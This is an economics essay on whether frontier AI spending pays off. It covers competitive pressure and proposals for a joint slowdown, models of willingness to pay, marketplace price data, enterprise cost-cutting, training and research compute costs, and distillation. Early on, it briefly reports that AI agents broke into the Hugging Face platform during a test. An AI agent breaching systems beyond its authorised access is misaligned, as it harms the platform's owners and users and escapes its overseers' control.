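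The following month, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to The AI Daily Brief, they believe competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

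One company can pause briefly on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A brief pause does little harm to a company's lead if rivals need longer than that to catch up.

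The requirements for a lasting slowdown depend on which version of the two-firm example is more accurate. If a late firm can catch up at moderate cost, each firm would hold back as long as it could see the other doing the same, so reliable inspection might be enough. In the original version, each firm gains by spending even when it knows its rival has stopped, so an agreement would also need penalties. With a stake of $55 billion and a cost of $50 billion, any fine over $5 billion would be enough.

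Critics suspect that Anthropic has commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days before its June proposal, and some White House officials see its warnings as a way to slow its rivals. The two-firm example gives this suspicion some support, since a joint halt raises each firm's profit from $10 billion to $60 billion. But the firms would earn this extra profit whether they wanted to reduce the danger from AI or only to save money, so their support for a joint halt doesn't reveal their motives.

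## How much more users will pay for a better model

Competition can explain why developers spend so much, but the income they compete for depends on how much more customers will pay when a model improves. People who expect the value of AI to outgrow its cost think customers will pay a great deal more, while those who expect diminishing returns disagree.

### A developer with no rivals

Hao and Merrill reduce this disagreement to one number. They imagine a developer that has no competitors and sells tokens from a single language model. Each potential customer has a minimum quality, below which the model is useless to them. A student may accept a rough first draft, while a hospital needs summaries of patient records that are almost never wrong. As the model improves, it meets more customers' minimums, and the developer can charge more per token.

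How fast the price rises depends on how many customers have high minimums and how many have low ones. Hao and Merrill assume that the number with a minimum near q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ), where quality q is the inverse of the model's prediction error. Adding up everyone whose minimum lies between 1 and q gives

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ,

or the natural logarithm of q if γ is 0. The highest price anyone will pay for a token is proportional to f(q). The table shows f(q) for three values of γ.

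| Quality | γ = −1 | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.88 |

If γ is −1, the price rises linearly with quality, so each doubling of quality adds twice as much as the one before. If γ is 0, each doubling adds the same amount, and if γ is 1, each adds half as much as the one before. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a reasonable but uncertain default and −1 as the most optimistic case.

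The developer can raise quality by building a larger model or by training it on more text. In the paper,

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β),

where n is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable connections), d is the number of training tokens, a and b measure how good the training methods are, and α and β are both about 0.3. Whichever term is smaller limits quality, so the developer should enlarge the model and the data together, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame. The developer then chooses n, d and the number of tokens to sell, t, to maximise its profit:

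profit = t × (ω × f(q) − δ × t) − (6nd + 2nt) / E.

The first part is revenue, the number of tokens times the price of each. The second part is the cost of computing. The remaining symbols are

- ω, which sets the overall level of prices,
- δ, the amount by which the price must fall to sell one more token, and
- E, the number of computing operations that a dollar buys.

Training takes about 6nd operations, and generating t tokens takes about 2nt.

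A developer with a better model can charge more per token and sell more tokens. Suppose γ is −1, quality is already high and running costs are small. Ten times as much training compute allows a model and a data set that are each about 3.2 times as large, which raises quality by 41%. Price and sales then both rise by about 41%. Even in this case, which is Hao and Merrill's most optimistic, a tenfold increase in training spending only doubles income if technology doesn't improve. For income to grow as fast as spending, as Altman's claim about value requires, γ would have to be about −3.3.

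The best training budget can still grow quickly in this model, because chips and algorithms improve every year.

### Is training spending growing too fast?

Hao and Merrill compared their model with trends published by Epoch AI. Each year, the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold, a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing, and algorithms become three times as efficient. For each value of γ, Hao and Merrill derive an upper bound on how fast a profit-maximising developer would raise its training spending.

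If γ is 0, the bound is 4.11 times a year (3 × 1.37). Since this is below the present rate of 5, Hao and Merrill conclude that training is growing faster than would maximise profit. If γ is −1, they put the bound at 7.59, which is above the present rate. The bound equals the present rate when γ is about −0.77, which means that the price of a token rises almost in proportion to quality.

The comparison mixes two units. The bound applies to dollars, but the fivefold growth is in computing operations. Since a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow only 5/1.37 = 3.65 times. That is close to the range of 2 to 3.5 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for the cost of leading models, and it is below 4.11. In the right units, the observed growth therefore falls within the bound at γ = 0, which reverses the paper's verdict. There is also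 a slip in the arithmetic for γ = −1, where the paper's own formula gives

1.37^(1.3/0.7) × 3^(1/0.7) = 8.62,

not 7.59. This makes the optimistic case slightly more generous.

Staying under the bound does not show that developers are spending the right amount, any more than driving under the speed limit shows that a driver is going the right way. Hao and Merrill expect that their bounds could be tightened, and the one for γ = 0 turns out to be very loose. Setting the derivative of profit to zero shows that, in this case,

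best training budget < (αω² / 4δ) × ln(q).

If ω and δ stay fixed, the budget can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of quality. Doubling quality from 10 to 20 would raise the maximum budget by 30%. Spending that grows by a factor of 3.65 each year would soon exceed that maximum.

The same method gives growth of about 5.5 times a year if γ is −1, and it matches the observed 3.65 if γ is about −0.82. Hao and Merrill's figure of −0.77 is roughly right because the mistake in units and the looseness of the bound nearly cancel out. If spending on leading models grows only 2 to 3.5 times a year, γ needs to be between about −0.5 and −0.8. For any of these values of γ, current growth makes sense in this model only if customers' willingness to pay rises much faster than in the default case.

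This conclusion assumes that the number of customers stays the same. If the number doubled and the new customers were willing to pay as much as the existing ones, the developer could sell twice as many tokens at each price. That would halve δ and, at γ = 0, roughly double the best training budget. A market that grew by a factor of 3.65 each year could therefore justify the present growth in spending even if γ were 0. Hao and Merrill's comparison doesn't include growth in the number of customers.

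Other assumptions make the economic model too favourable to spending. It ties the maximum price of a token to the number of customers an AI model is good enough for, but new customers usually increase sales without raising the price existing customers pay. If better quality increased sales but did not change the price, the best training budget would grow at most about twofold a year, even with γ at −1. The economic model also treats training data as free. If data ran out, the amount available would determine the best size for an AI model, and cheaper chips would reduce the cost of training instead of encouraging a larger model. The current growth in training spending would then be too fast for any value of γ.

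Hardware could also stop improving. Spending would then have to grow fivefold each year for compute to grow fivefold, which is just above the maximum the paper's formula allows (4.80, though the paper prints 4.66).

On the other hand, the model leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up research, which would make algorithms improve faster. It also assumes that γ is at least −1, so it can't be used to test whether Altman is right. Because it treats the developer as a monopolist, it can't show what happens when a rival offers something nearly as good for a tenth of the price.

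### What buyers pay for quality

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of AI models by changing one line of code. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined its data with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that open-weight models cost about 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score on an intelligence index. Yet in December 2025 open-weight models handled only about a quarter of the tokens.

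Most buyers were therefore paying several times more for something the index doesn't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models may have abilities the tests miss, or that buyers may value a known brand, customer support or privacy. A developer could earn a premium for any of these without making its model more intelligent.

More intelligent models also cost more, but only modestly. A model that scored one point higher on the index cost about 3.9% more per token, so ten extra points went with a price about 48% higher. The score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices. These are also posted prices, and a high price is evidence of willingness to pay only if people buy at it.

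The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price paid per token barely changed during 2025. Many buyers chose better models at the old price when they could have had the same quality for almost nothing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in OpenRouter data up to October 2026. For a given level of quality, prices fell 71% a year, while the average price paid fell only 17%.

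People evidently value better models, but developers have not raised prices in the way Hao and Merrill's model predicts. If γ were −0.82 and training compute grew fivefold a year, a monopolist would nearly double its price per token every year. Anthropic instead launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price. OpenAI did charge 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, but one launch is not enough to establish a trend. Competition is the most likely reason for the steady prices. Newer models also tend to use more tokens on each task, so the price per task can rise even when the price per token stays constant.

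The growth has been in volume. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose more than 13,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Part of this increase reflects OpenRouter's success at attracting customers, though Zhang and colleagues found that its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across its products. Such growth can fund larger training runs even if no customer pays more per token.

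Much of that volume doesn't need the best model. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens from scored models came from those scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored over 0.7. Demand for capability also varied by type of work, with average scores of 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Users didn't always pay more for higher-stakes work. Those doing legal work paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens, while those doing search engine optimisation, which helps web pages rank higher in search results, paid $1.40.

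### How demand responds to price and quality

To measure how buyers react to price alone, Demirer and colleagues looked at open-weight models that several companies host. Since every host runs the same model, differences in price don't reflect differences in its quality. They estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more revenue. Customers themselves may respond less strongly, because OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

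The response of the whole market should be even weaker. Many of the extra tokens that a cheap host sells come from other hosts, and hosts couldn't gain tokens from each other this way if they all cut prices by 10%. If the elasticity for the whole market is below 1 in size, a general fall in prices reduces the industry's revenue, at least in the short run. Over several years, the response could be much larger as businesses find new uses for cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found some evidence of this. As some fast models became very cheap, people used them for so many more tasks that total use rose sharply. It also found that businesses with critical work kept paying high prices, while hobbyists moved to cheaper models.

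Zhang and colleagues used weekly data on 261 model versions to estimate together how capability and price affect a version's share of use. One standard deviation of capability equals roughly a year of progress in the average model that people paid for. At the same price, an extra standard deviation multiplied a version's share by about fifteen. Raising the price by 1% reduced the share by only about 0.7%.

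Taken literally, these two numbers imply that a developer with a year's lead could charge about 50 times as much as a rival and keep the same share. That isn't believable, because the estimate of buyers' sensitivity to price is too low. If a 1% price rise really reduced a developer's sales by only 0.7%, the developer could increase its revenue by charging more, and most developers would already have done so. Zhang and colleagues warn that more expensive models may have advantages that the study's data don't capture, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. If a 1% price rise actually reduced sales by 2%, a developer with the same lead could charge only about four times as much as its rival.

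The value of a lead in capability also depends on what the model is used for. An extra standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's share of traffic by about 21 in programming and by 4 to 9 in most other uses. In trivia it multiplied share by only 1.7, and that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. Programming made up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classified, so a developer's income from a better model depends heavily on whether programmers notice the improvement. Across the whole marketplace, the multiplier fell from about 24 to 13 after May 2025. By then, a few leading models of similar ability had most of the traffic.

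These estimates measure how strongly buyers prefer a better model to a worse one on sale at the same time, not how much more they would spend if every model improved. If all developers advanced by a year together, their shares would stay the same, and any extra income would come from new customers or new uses. A fifteenfold gain in share is therefore good evidence that falling behind is expensive, which supports the competitive explanation of AI spending. It is much weaker evidence that the industry as a whole will earn more.

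OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT directly rarely appear in its data. On Azure, where Demirer and colleagues could follow individual firms, about half of those using AI in mid-2025 used only one model. Most firms that used several still did over 90% of their work with one.

### A few large customers

A developer's revenue can also depend on a few buyers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. That is about $550 million each.

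Some investors had guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell coding assistants, though neither has been confirmed. A company like Cursor will pay for a better model only if its own subscribers will pay for a better assistant, and both products already let users choose models from Anthropic's rivals. If Claude lost its lead in coding, programmers could switch models without cancelling their subscriptions, and a large part of this revenue could go to those rivals.

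Past sales are a poorer guide to γ when revenue is concentrated in a few buyers. In Hao and Merrill's model, customers' minimums form a smooth curve, so a slightly better model earns slightly more. But when two buyers bring in 24% of revenue, a small improvement may earn nothing or win a contract worth half a billion dollars.

Axios notes that Anthropic depends more than other AI developers on business customers, who pay more than individuals. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers in April 2026, according to the payments company Ramp. Soon afterwards, many businesses began to complain about their bills.

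### The backlash over AI bills

In early 2026 some technology companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a fad known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta ran an internal competition for it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should be using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Nvidia profits from token use because most AI developers run its chips.

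By June, companies had grown more worried about the cost of AI. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported that Meta, Uber and the telecoms company AT&T were limiting employees' use of AI and that Amazon had dropped a leaderboard that ranked staff by how much they used it. Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Vincent Gusdorf, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told O'Brien that AI makes it very easy to create something you don't need.

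The new limits still allow a lot of spending. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber's limit is $1,500 a month for each employee, or $18,000 a year. The heaviest-spending firms in Ramp's data were paying about $7,500 a month per employee. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200, which would still come to $50,000 over 250 working days. A company that lets an engineer spend this much must think some of the work is very valuable. It has rejected the last and least useful part of the spending, some of which employees may have done only to climb a leaderboard.

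Switching to cheaper models threatens developers more than a cap does. Blake also reports that AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending each request to the cheapest suitable model. AT&T wants open-weight models to handle 60% to 70% of its requests, up from 40%. In June, PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) described a similar shift among other companies and warned that it could slow the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI.

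A company that sorts its requests this way pays for a frontier model only when the better results are worth the extra money. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers with the least at stake will move to cheap open models and that those with the most at stake will stay. The developer has to lower its prices for the customers in between to keep them. Income from a better model would then come increasingly from the hardest work. That would help a developer whose next model can do something new and hurt one whose next model is only slightly better at everything.

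OpenAI has responded to such customers by selling three versions of GPT-5.6 at different prices and arguing that a more expensive model can cost less per finished task. The leading developers have so far kept growing despite the complaints. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the three months after newspapers began reporting them, though some customers may take longer than that to switch.

### What buyers say they save

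The complaints would matter less if customers were saving a lot. Bain's survey of 951 companies, reported by Axios, found that 37% had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%. Of the companies that measured their savings, nearly 40% had saved 10% or less. Axios applied this figure to all the companies surveyed, but it excludes any that never measured their savings. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports more encouraging figures from the same survey, in which 43% saved more than 10% and 14% saved more than 21%.

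A small percentage saving can still be a good return. A company with annual costs of $1 billion that saves 5% gains $50 million a year. If the AI cost $10 million, that is an excellent investment, even though the company is among the disappointing 40%. The survey compares savings with targets, but the return depends on what the AI cost. Bain also discusses generative AI as the latest in a series of automation projects that includes much older software, so some of the disappointment may have little to do with current models. Still, 90% of the companies planned to raise their budgets, and 44% expected to pay for new AI projects with savings from earlier ones. If those savings fall short, some of the planned spending may never happen.

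*Look Past Productivity to Get Real Value from AI* (2026), from the rival consultancy BCG, reports weaker results. It finds that only 6% of companies see meaningful value from AI in lower costs and higher revenue, although 82% of chief executives are more optimistic about the return than they were a year earlier. Both consultancies earn money by helping companies with AI projects, so they have a reason to describe the problem as a management problem.

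If they are right, a better model won't help many customers much for now. In Bain's survey, the most common barrier to progress was access to the company's own data, which 41% of companies named. Only 7% ran agents without human supervision, and 38% required a person to approve what the agents did. Half of the companies that met their savings targets let agents work with limited supervision, compared with 38% of those that fell short. A more reliable model could persuade the others to do the same, so an improvement in quality might be worth a lot to them.

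Once AI does a task well, users have little reason to pay more for a model that does it better. Bain describes a finance team at Amazon that uses AI to summarise changes in tax rules. Each summary used to take 26 minutes and now takes 2, and the experts accept four-fifths of them without changes. A better model can save the team at most another two minutes per summary, so to earn much more from this customer, a developer needs a model that can do some of the team's other work.

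## What the next gain in capability costs

A better model can be worth building even if customers pay only a little more for it, as long as it costs little enough to make. Published figures for that cost vary widely because they include different expenses. Bengio and colleagues' figure of $500 million for a frontier model covers the computing for one training run, but not staff, data, inference or earlier research.

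### The bill for a new model

The final training run produces the model a developer releases. Companies rarely publish its cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $130 million with every input at its lowest and about $1.2 billion with every input at its highest. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but outsiders can't narrow it much further.

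Cottier and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest final training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, or about 80-fold every five years. At 3.5 times a year, the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, the cost would grow more than 500-fold in five years. Cottier and colleagues also found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4, while energy made up 2% to 6% of the total.

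Developers use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. They run small-scale experiments, generate artificial training data, test ideas that fail and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

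| Company | Research compute in a year | Share spent on final runs | Research compute per dollar of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

All three shares are rough estimates. OpenAI's accounts spread part of its research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI guessed meant two. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a single video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Still, the final run was by far the smaller part of each company's bill.

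If OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to final-run compute held, a next-generation training run costing $1 billion to $10 billion would come with roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of research compute. This overstates the cost of any one model, because a year's experiments serve several models and some of the findings stay useful for years. The ratio can also change quickly, so the cost of final runs alone can wrongly suggest that developing models is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

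Data may become a larger expense. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train on data sets approaching that size. In mathematics and programming, a model can write its own practice problems and software can check the answers, so the main cost of more data is computing. Nobody has a cheap way to check a business strategy or a short story, and a model that trains on its own unchecked work can accumulate errors. Gains in those fields may therefore depend on paying people to write and judge examples.

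The price of computing has also stopped falling, at least for now. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the rental price of a chip-hour has risen about 30% in 2026. The most likely cause is buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and part of that increase pays for higher prices rather than more computing.

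### What better methods save

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. It rises when researchers find better model designs, cleaner data or faster ways to train. Bengio and colleagues report gains of about threefold a year, but say that studies are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate about sixfold a year.

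The difference matters a lot because the gains compound. Suppose training a model with a given capability costs $1 billion today, and training one with ten times as much compute costs $10 billion. If chip prices stay the same, better methods change those costs as follows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Same capability in one year | Same capability in two years | The $10 billion model in one year |
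| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | $500 million | $250 million | $5 billion |
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $3.3 billion |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $28 million | $1.7 billion |

Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the top of their range might cut the compute needed for a given capability 10- to 100-fold by 2030. That looks like a slip, since four years of sixfold yearly gains would cut it about 1,300-fold. A 10- to 100-fold cut over four years implies yearly gains of only about 1.8- to 3.2-fold.

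Under Altman's logarithmic law, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. The last column shows how better methods reduce that increase. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer that takes one step a year pays only 1.7 times as much for each step as for the previous one.

Waiting for costs to fall can turn a bad investment into a good one. In the equal-gains case of the four-model example, the third model cost $10 billion and added $2 billion in value. If the developer waited a year and its total cost fell sixfold, the same model would cost $1.7 billion and make a small profit. A developer without rivals should often wait, but one with rivals may lose its customers in the meantime.

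Waiting also works only if somebody keeps doing the research, and research uses compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms. If the model is right, a slowdown in compute would slow that discovery too, and the savings in the table would shrink when developers were relying on them.

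*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett still concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, because many useful ideas had taken little compute to find. However, a count of ideas doesn't show how much each one saved, and those that took the most compute to develop could account for most of the gains.

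### Forecasts built on compute alone

Many AI forecasts assume that a more capable model needs a larger training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, might be possible by 2030. It would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than almost any company could afford. He warned that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken his argument.

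If methods become three times as efficient each year, they will be 729 times as efficient after six years. A capability that would have taken 2 × 10²⁹ operations with the methods of 2024 would then take about 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2030, or 14 times GPT-4's compute. Many companies could afford that much compute. The largest developers might still spend hundreds of billions, but they would get a far more capable model for the money than the forecast implied.

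Anthropic has supplied some evidence that this is already happening. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after the first and usually largest stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that the company had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

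A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $120 million to $560 million under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed, rental prices and how fully developers use their chips. Even at the top of that range, one run would be less than 6% of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on future models in the first half of 2026. The rest must have gone to experiments, other models, or larger models that the company had not yet released.

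The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting Kaplan. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards good answers. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so competitors' costs may be higher.

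Epoch AI once extrapolated from past growth that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. That forecast could be correct, but using it to count the most capable models would miss several of Anthropic's.

If Anthropic's experience is typical, the usual growth rates understate the role of algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms supply about 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, they supply just over half. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms, which fits the higher figure better, though he also stressed that compute remains essential to research.

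Pretraining loss, which measures prediction error, has also become a poor guide to capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. So even if Ord is right that halving the error takes a million times the compute, his calculation doesn't show what the next gain in capability will cost.

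Even the prediction error has departed from its earlier trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that in OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models, the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The second rate is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI measured the error on its own computer code, which may not represent other text. Measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. A developer that valued its models by their prediction error would therefore have underestimated its progress in the years of Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and overestimated it more recently.

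### Why a copy costs less

Better methods also help rivals. If they cut training costs sixfold each year, matching today's $1 billion model would cost $167 million in a year and $28 million in two. The leader's next step becomes cheaper by the same factor, so it still costs ten times as much as matching today's model. But many more companies can afford a $28 million training run than a $1 billion one.

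A rival can also skip much of the research. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute on final runs, since others have already shown which ideas work. Suppose the leader had OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training, so that its $1 billion run brought total spending to $10.4 billion. If a follower one year later had a $167 million run and MiniMax's ratio, it would spend about $740 million in total, or 7% as much.

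That example probably understates the follower's costs. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its ratio is close to OpenAI's. A ratio like that would put the follower's cost at $1.4 billion. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. The follower also has to learn the better methods, which leading developers now try to keep secret.

Some of those methods also work well only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A follower with a small budget would gain little from copying it. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that experiments often need a lot of compute to show whether an idea works at scale. But a shortage of chips pushes smaller companies to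 try risky ideas that save compute, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has found several that work.

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. The follower trains its model on the answers of a better one, without having to repeat the failures that went into building it. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning one model with the reasoning of another, not counting the much larger cost of the model's original training. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

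Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it can't by itself produce a new leading model. But a company that pays to develop a frontier model reveals some of its research when it sells access, because competitors could use any answer it sells to train their own models.

### The cost of completing a task

Developers must pay to run a model after building it, and longer tasks take more computing. If cost rose in proportion to length, an eight-hour task would cost eight times as much as a one-hour task, as it does with a human worker. Mistakes can make the cost rise faster. Suppose an agent costs $5 per hour of work and has a 90% chance of getting each hour's work right. Each successful one-hour task then costs $5.56 on average. The agent completes an eight-hour task only 43% of the time, so if it has to start again after every failure, each success costs about $93, or 17 times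 as much as the one-hour task. If it could catch each mistake within the hour and redo only that hour's work, the eight-hour task would cost about $44 plus the cost of checking.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looked for this pattern in real agents. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent succeeds at in half of its attempts. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task of that length by the length to get an hourly cost, which he compared with the $120 an hour of a human software engineer.

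The hourly cost rose steeply as agents approached their limits. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most efficient and $13 near its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a two-hour task cost about $240 instead of $10, though it was less than three times as long. Since GPT-5 would fail half of the two-hour tasks, a customer who could spot the failures would pay about $480 for each success, twice the price of the engineer. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses would fall further behind the headline results.

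He listed several weaknesses himself. The chart covered only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's were estimated from an older model that may have been more expensive. A more basic problem is that his method treats the spending limit as the cost of the work. METR's chart shows how an agent's time horizon grows as the limit on spending per task rises. Raising the limit to $100 might let an agent finish a few eight-hour tasks, which would raise its measured horizon, while the two-hour tasks it finishes still cost $2 each. If the horizon is then two hours, Ord's method divides $100 by two and gives $50 an hour for work that actually cost $1 an hour.

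METR's records of individual tasks are evidence against Ord's conclusion. Successful runs near each model's limit have typically cost around 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen from one leading model to the next. Including failed runs raises it for some reasoning models but makes little difference for most. These figures leave out the time people spend checking the work, and agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. They are still better evidence than the chart, because they measure what the agents spent on each task. Longer tasks do cost more, but the case that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people is weak.

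The price of a fixed capability has meanwhile fallen steeply, though estimates of the rate differ. Zhang and colleagues found a 71% yearly fall on OpenRouter, which makes a given quality about 3.4 times cheaper each year. Altman's figure was tenfold a year. The thousandfold fall over two years for models as good as GPT-4 works out at about 32-fold a year. The estimates probably differ partly because they track different capabilities, since prices can collapse once very small models become good enough for a task. Lower prices reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms, so they don't directly measure efficiency.

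These rates limit how long high costs could delay the use of a new ability. An agent that costs twice as much as a person would become cheaper than the person in about seven months at Zhang and colleagues' rate, and in under four months at Altman's. The delay would grow only if each new generation of agents started out costing more relative to a person than the last.

Customers' bills can rise even as the price of any given task falls. If the cost per token at a given quality falls by 71% in a year, but an agent takes on a job that uses five times as many tokens, that job costs 45% more than the previous year's. Whether the longer job is a good deal depends on how much more it is worth.

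## How long a better model keeps earning, and for whom

A developer pays for a model before launch and can earn the money back only while customers still prefer it. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion a year after running costs. It breaks even after 18 months. If a better model takes its customers after four months, the developer has recovered only $0.67 billion, or 22% of the development cost. To break even in four months, the model would have to bring in $9 billion a year after running costs.

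### Profit counted model by model

In August 2025 Amodei argued on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that a developer can make money on every model and still report a larger loss each year. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. Each later model also earns twice its cost, but costs ten times as much as the one before. The table shows the company's accounts in billions of dollars. The last row shows the result if the company then trains another $10 billion model instead of a $100 billion one.

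| Year | Income from the previous model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2026 | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Each year's accounts set the income from one model against the cost of its much larger successor, so the company loses money for as long as costs grow tenfold a year. It makes a profit once they stop growing. But *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit and loss accounts) warns that if a developer stops releasing better models, open alternatives will catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. The company might then never collect the $20 billion in the last row.

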